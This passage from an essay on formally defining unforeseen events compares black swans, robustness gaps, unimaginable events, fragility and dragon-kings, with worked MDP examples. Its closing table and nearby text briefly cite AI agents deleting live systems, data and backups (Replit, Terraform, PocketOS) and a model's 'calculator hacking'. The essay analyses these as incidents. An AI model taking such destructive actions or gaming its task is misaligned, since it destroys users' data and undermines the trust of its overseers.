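The proof is valid, but the assumptions are doubtful. The second assumption requires an endless series of ever worse events, so it is false in any world with a finite number of states. In the inspection example, nothing worse than ruin occurs. Santoli and Siebenbrunner derive this assumption partly from a version of Murphy's law by which everything worse than an actual event also happens. This law implies that if a cup breaks, every imaginable war must happen at some time, because a war is worse than a broken cup.

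They support the first assumption with the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will finish. They concede that this proof does not fully establish it. The proof is therefore weak evidence that unimaginable events must happen, although history gives better reasons to expect them.

The definition also includes trivial events, such as the discovery of a harmless beetle that nobody could have imagined. Santoli and Siebenbrunner say that large consequences follow from their definition, but they prove only that at least one unimaginable event is worse than some other event.

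### Fragility, which needs no observer

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, measure a property of the thing at risk instead of defining a surprising event. An object is fragile if its worst losses grow quickly when its surroundings become more variable. In simplified form,

fragility = increase in average severe loss / increase in downside spread

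The average severe loss counts outcomes as zero unless they fall beyond a chosen threshold. The downside spread is the average distance between the source of stress and its central value, with values on the good side counted as zero.

Suppose a machine breaks if its vibration exceeds 10, causing a loss of 1,000. Vibration is normally distributed with a mean of 5. If the standard deviation rises from 2 to 3, the expected loss rises from about 6 to 48. For a stronger machine that breaks only above 15, the same change raises the expected loss from almost zero to about 0.4. The weaker machine is therefore about 100 times as fragile. This fragility does not depend on what the operator believes, so measuring it is compatible with Taleb's warning that surprise depends on the observer.

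Taleb and Douady also propose a way to look for fragility with an unreliable model. Harm to a fragile object grows faster than the stress on it. For example, a person who jumps down a millimetre thousands of times is unharmed, but one jump from thirty feet can be fatal. A tester can therefore increase the stress in the model and check whether the harm accelerates. Taleb and Douady compare this to measuring a child with an inaccurate ruler, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing.

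This works well for the earlier example of 100 driverless cars that share ten remote assistants. On an ordinary day, about five cars are waiting. If each car needs help twice as often, about nine are waiting, and if the rate doubles again, 50 are waiting. A load test would reveal this acceleration even if nobody had predicted a fire at a substation.

The test would fail for the vibrating machine if damage appeared only at the breaking point, because trials at vibration levels of 5, 7 and 9 would show no harm.

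### The definitions side by side

Taleb's informal account and the four formal treatments differ on most points:

| | Taleb's black swan | S-black swan | Large robustness gap | Unimaginable event | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is rare? | The event, in the observer's experience | The state-action pair, in the true model | Nothing need be | Nothing need be | Nothing need be |
| What is severe? | The effect, good or bad | The underestimate of the loss | The average reward lost by choosing the wrong policy | Nothing need be | The growth of the worst losses |
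| Whose expectations count? | A given observer's | The planner's | The planner's or its designers' | A given observer's | Nobody's |
| Does hindsight matter? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Is the state in the perceived model? | Often not | Yes, with zero weight | It can be absent, ruled out or mispriced | No | The definition uses no perceived model |

The three definitions that refer to a planner or observer also classify errors in the inspection example differently:

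| Perceived model | S-black swan | Robustness gap | Unimaginable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin absent | no | 9 | yes |
| Probability zero, loss correct | no | 9 | no |
| Probability correct, loss priced at 50 | no | 9 | no |
| Probability zero, loss priced at 50 | yes | 9 | no |

Only the robustness gap detects all four errors. It also counts missed gains, and in this respect it is closer to Taleb's idea than the S-black swan is, because his black swans include beneficial surprises.

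A definition for planners can reasonably leave out hindsight, because planners have to choose before the event. Hindsight matters afterwards, when investigators ask whether anyone could have foreseen it.

### What unawareness changes

Lee and colleagues handle unawareness by adding the missing state to the perceived model with its true reward and a probability of zero. This works for an analyst who already knows the true model. But Lee and colleagues present it as a step that the human or agent can take, and an agent that can list a state and its true reward is no longer unaware of it.

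Halpern and colleagues focus on unknown actions because an agent can find new states by using actions it already knows, but it may never find new actions that way. They therefore add a special "explore" action, and the agent's prospects depend on how fast its chance of discovering a new action falls with each failed attempt.

If attempt number t succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the chance of finding nothing in 99 attempts is 1%. If the probability is instead 1/(t + 1)², that chance is 50.5%, and it never falls below 50% however long the agent tries. In that case no algorithm can reliably learn to act well. The same arithmetic would apply to safety reviews that look for dangers missing from a model, so more reviews would help only if the chance of finding something does not fall too quickly.

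They consider unknown states no major problem and rely on standard methods such as RMAX to handle them. RMAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, so it keeps trying unfamiliar actions. It is the opposite of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. In the inspection example, with two states, a reward range of 1,000 and a permitted error of 1 per decision, RMAX's formula requires at least 512 billion skipped inspections before the algorithm treats the effects of skipping as known. About five billion of those skips would ruin a machine. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and an agent could learn from far fewer trials in practice.

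If ruin is permanent, any agent meets the guarantee, even one that ruins its machine on the first day. The guarantee compares the agent with the best available policy, using each policy's performance from its worst starting state. Here that state is an already ruined machine, from which all policies do equally badly.

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) give the agent an expert who can point out what it is missing. In their medical example, a pharmacologist objects to a prescription because the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The expert speaks up only when the agent asks for help or performs poorly.

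Judging by results is risky when the danger is rare. An operator who skips inspections gets a reward of 0 each time until the machine breaks, which is better than the −1 from the best policy. Unless the operator asked, an expert who judges by results would say nothing until the machine was ruined. An expert who objected to the action itself could step in at the first skipped inspection.

### Dragon-kings and warning signs

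Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes and other extreme events, argues that many of them are predictable. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he uses "dragon-kings" to mean extremes that do not fit the pattern of smaller events of the same type. He finds them among financial losses, earthquakes, epileptic seizures and the sounds that materials make as they fail.

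*Prediction* (2010) presents the dragon-king concept as a direct rebuttal of the black swan idea. If a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop growing, nothing distinguishes it from other small earthquakes at the start. A dragon-king has its own mechanism, which can leave traces beforehand. Sornette describes some of these traces in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025). Near a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small shocks, its fluctuations grow, and its parts increasingly move together.

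Sornette reports that his group warned of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese stock markets. He and Dmitry Chernov also examined more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters and found that organisations had suppressed signs of danger. For example, engineers had data showing that cold increased the damage to the space shuttle Challenger's seals, but managers launched it at 2°C in 1986, and it exploded.

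Some of the incidents above fit this account. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and Waymo's hotline had failed six months before the San Francisco blackout. In these cases, sharing information more effectively might have helped more than improving the theory of unforeseen events.

But a study that starts from disasters cannot show how well warning signs predict them. If 90% of factories that exploded had ignored a warning, but so had 90% of those that never exploded, ignoring a warning would have no predictive value. Taleb's third criterion is a reason to be wary of this kind of evidence. Forecasts are stronger evidence, but judging them also requires a count of false alarms, which Sornette's essay does not give.

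Warning signs also appear only if a system changes before it fails. The machine in the inspection example has the same 1% risk at every skipped inspection and gives no warning. In San Francisco, by contrast, requests for remote help rose and responses slowed before Waymo suspended its service.

Taleb's definition is compatible with Sornette's forecasts, because a crash that one group foresees is a black swan only for the people it surprises.

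### Can a Markov decision process include the unforeseen?

The economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, which people can measure, from *uncertainty*, which they can't. Decision theorists often take Knightian uncertainty to mean that a planner knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. A robust planner can handle this kind of uncertainty by preparing for the worst case. Santoli and Siebenbrunner argue that unimaginable events involve a stronger kind, in which the planner doesn't know all the possible outcomes. Barth and Schreft note that Knight never stated whether the outcomes must be known.

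*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual formalisms of machine learning, including the MDP, rule out the truly unforeseen. They normally assume that a system will operate in the same world it trained in. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in many ways, but somebody still has to specify in advance what can vary. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) endorses the criticism.

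Discounting adds to the problem. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 that comes 1,000 steps later counts as only 0.04, too little to justify an inspection that reduces reward by 1. Some algorithms avoid discounting by maximising average reward over time, but Lehman and colleagues point out that these algorithms often assume the agent can recover from any failure.

Lehman and colleagues contrast this with evolution, which has no model of the future. It produces many kinds of organism, and those that cannot cope with new conditions die out. This protects life as a whole much better than it protects any one species. Trilobites, for example, became extinct after more than 200 million years. A company could copy this approach with a thousand different machines, but not with a single irreplaceable database.

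The criticism is correct for a planner that solves a single MDP, because the planner cannot account for a state missing from its model. It is too strong as a claim about MDPs in general. Comparing a true model with a perceived one describes an unforeseen state precisely, but only someone who knows both models can make the comparison. A modeller can also represent a changing world by including the date in the state, but has to think of the possible changes first.

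The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. Lehman and colleagues quote him as writing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to "every conceivable event". The best argument for this Bayesian position is that any choice implies a probability. An operator who pays 1 to avoid a possible loss of 1,000 acts as if the chance of that loss were at least 1 in 1,000, and one who refuses acts as if it were no higher than that.

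The argument even covers dangers that nobody has named. Lehman and colleagues recommend that an aeroplane carry more fuel than its route requires, because spare fuel helps in many unexpected situations. A Bayesian could model this without listing every possible delay, by giving a probability and a loss to a single state, "something delays the landing".

Such a catch-all state works for the aeroplane because many different problems have the same remedy. It is less useful when the planner does not know what would help. If "something else goes wrong" has a 1% chance after both inspecting and skipping, it lowers both scores equally and gives no reason to inspect. Cohen and Hutter's agent deals with this by treating actions nobody has taken before as suspect, so it also avoids many harmless ones.

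An implied probability may not reflect any judgement, either. One operator might skip inspections because he studied 10,000 similar machines and found no failures, while another might skip them because the possibility of ruin never occurred to him. Both act as if the risk were below 1 in 1,000, but only the first has evidence for it. The Bayesian reply is right that a probability model can describe either choice, but this gives the second operator no reason to look for the possibility he missed.

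### The definitions applied to the cases

The table below applies the formal definitions to the main incidents and experiments. For unimaginable events, the observer is the software that made the choice. Where nobody has calculated the gap, calling it "large" is a judgement, and "fragile" appears only where there is some evidence that harm accelerates with stress. The table omits the Replit deletion because the agent may have had full information about what the database contained.

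None of the cases clearly meets both conditions for an S-black swan. Prather's drowning comes closest, but there is no evidence of what probability the planners gave it. In most of the real incidents, somebody knew of the danger or could have looked it up, so whether they count as black swans in Taleb's sense depends on the observer.

| Case | Unmodelled state or error | Did anyone know beforehand? | Natural or provoked? | Formal definitions met |
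|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prather's drowning, 1961 | An open faceplate in water, with its danger underestimated | The planners knew it could open | Natural | Probably a large gap; possibly an S-black swan |
| Simulated plans on Wall | No missing state; the model halved the effect of actions | Apparently not | Natural, from a data error | Large gap |
| Lavaland | Lava, on the map but with an arbitrary or missing price | The experimenters did, but not the imagined designer | Provoked | Large gap |
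| KataGo's rings | A legal position that the network badly misjudges | Apparently nobody before the researchers | Provoked | Large gap against that opponent |
| Tempe, 2018 | A pedestrian's goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, absent | Uber's trainers and operators | Natural | Large gap; unimaginable for the software |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Hundreds of cars waiting at once, with the harm underestimated | Partly, from smaller outages and an earlier hotline failure | Natural | Probably a large gap; fragile |
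| Gemini CLI, 2025 | A missing destination folder, treated as impossible (cause disputed) | Nobody in the session | Natural | Large gap if no backup existed |
| Terraform deletion, 2026 | Live systems in the deletion list, which the owner ruled out | The state file listed them, but the owner did not check | Natural | Large gap |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Loss of the backups along with the live data | Probably the hosting company | Natural | Large gap |
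| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 | A known behaviour, with its probability underestimated 21-fold | OpenAI | Natural | None shown, because nobody estimated the loss |
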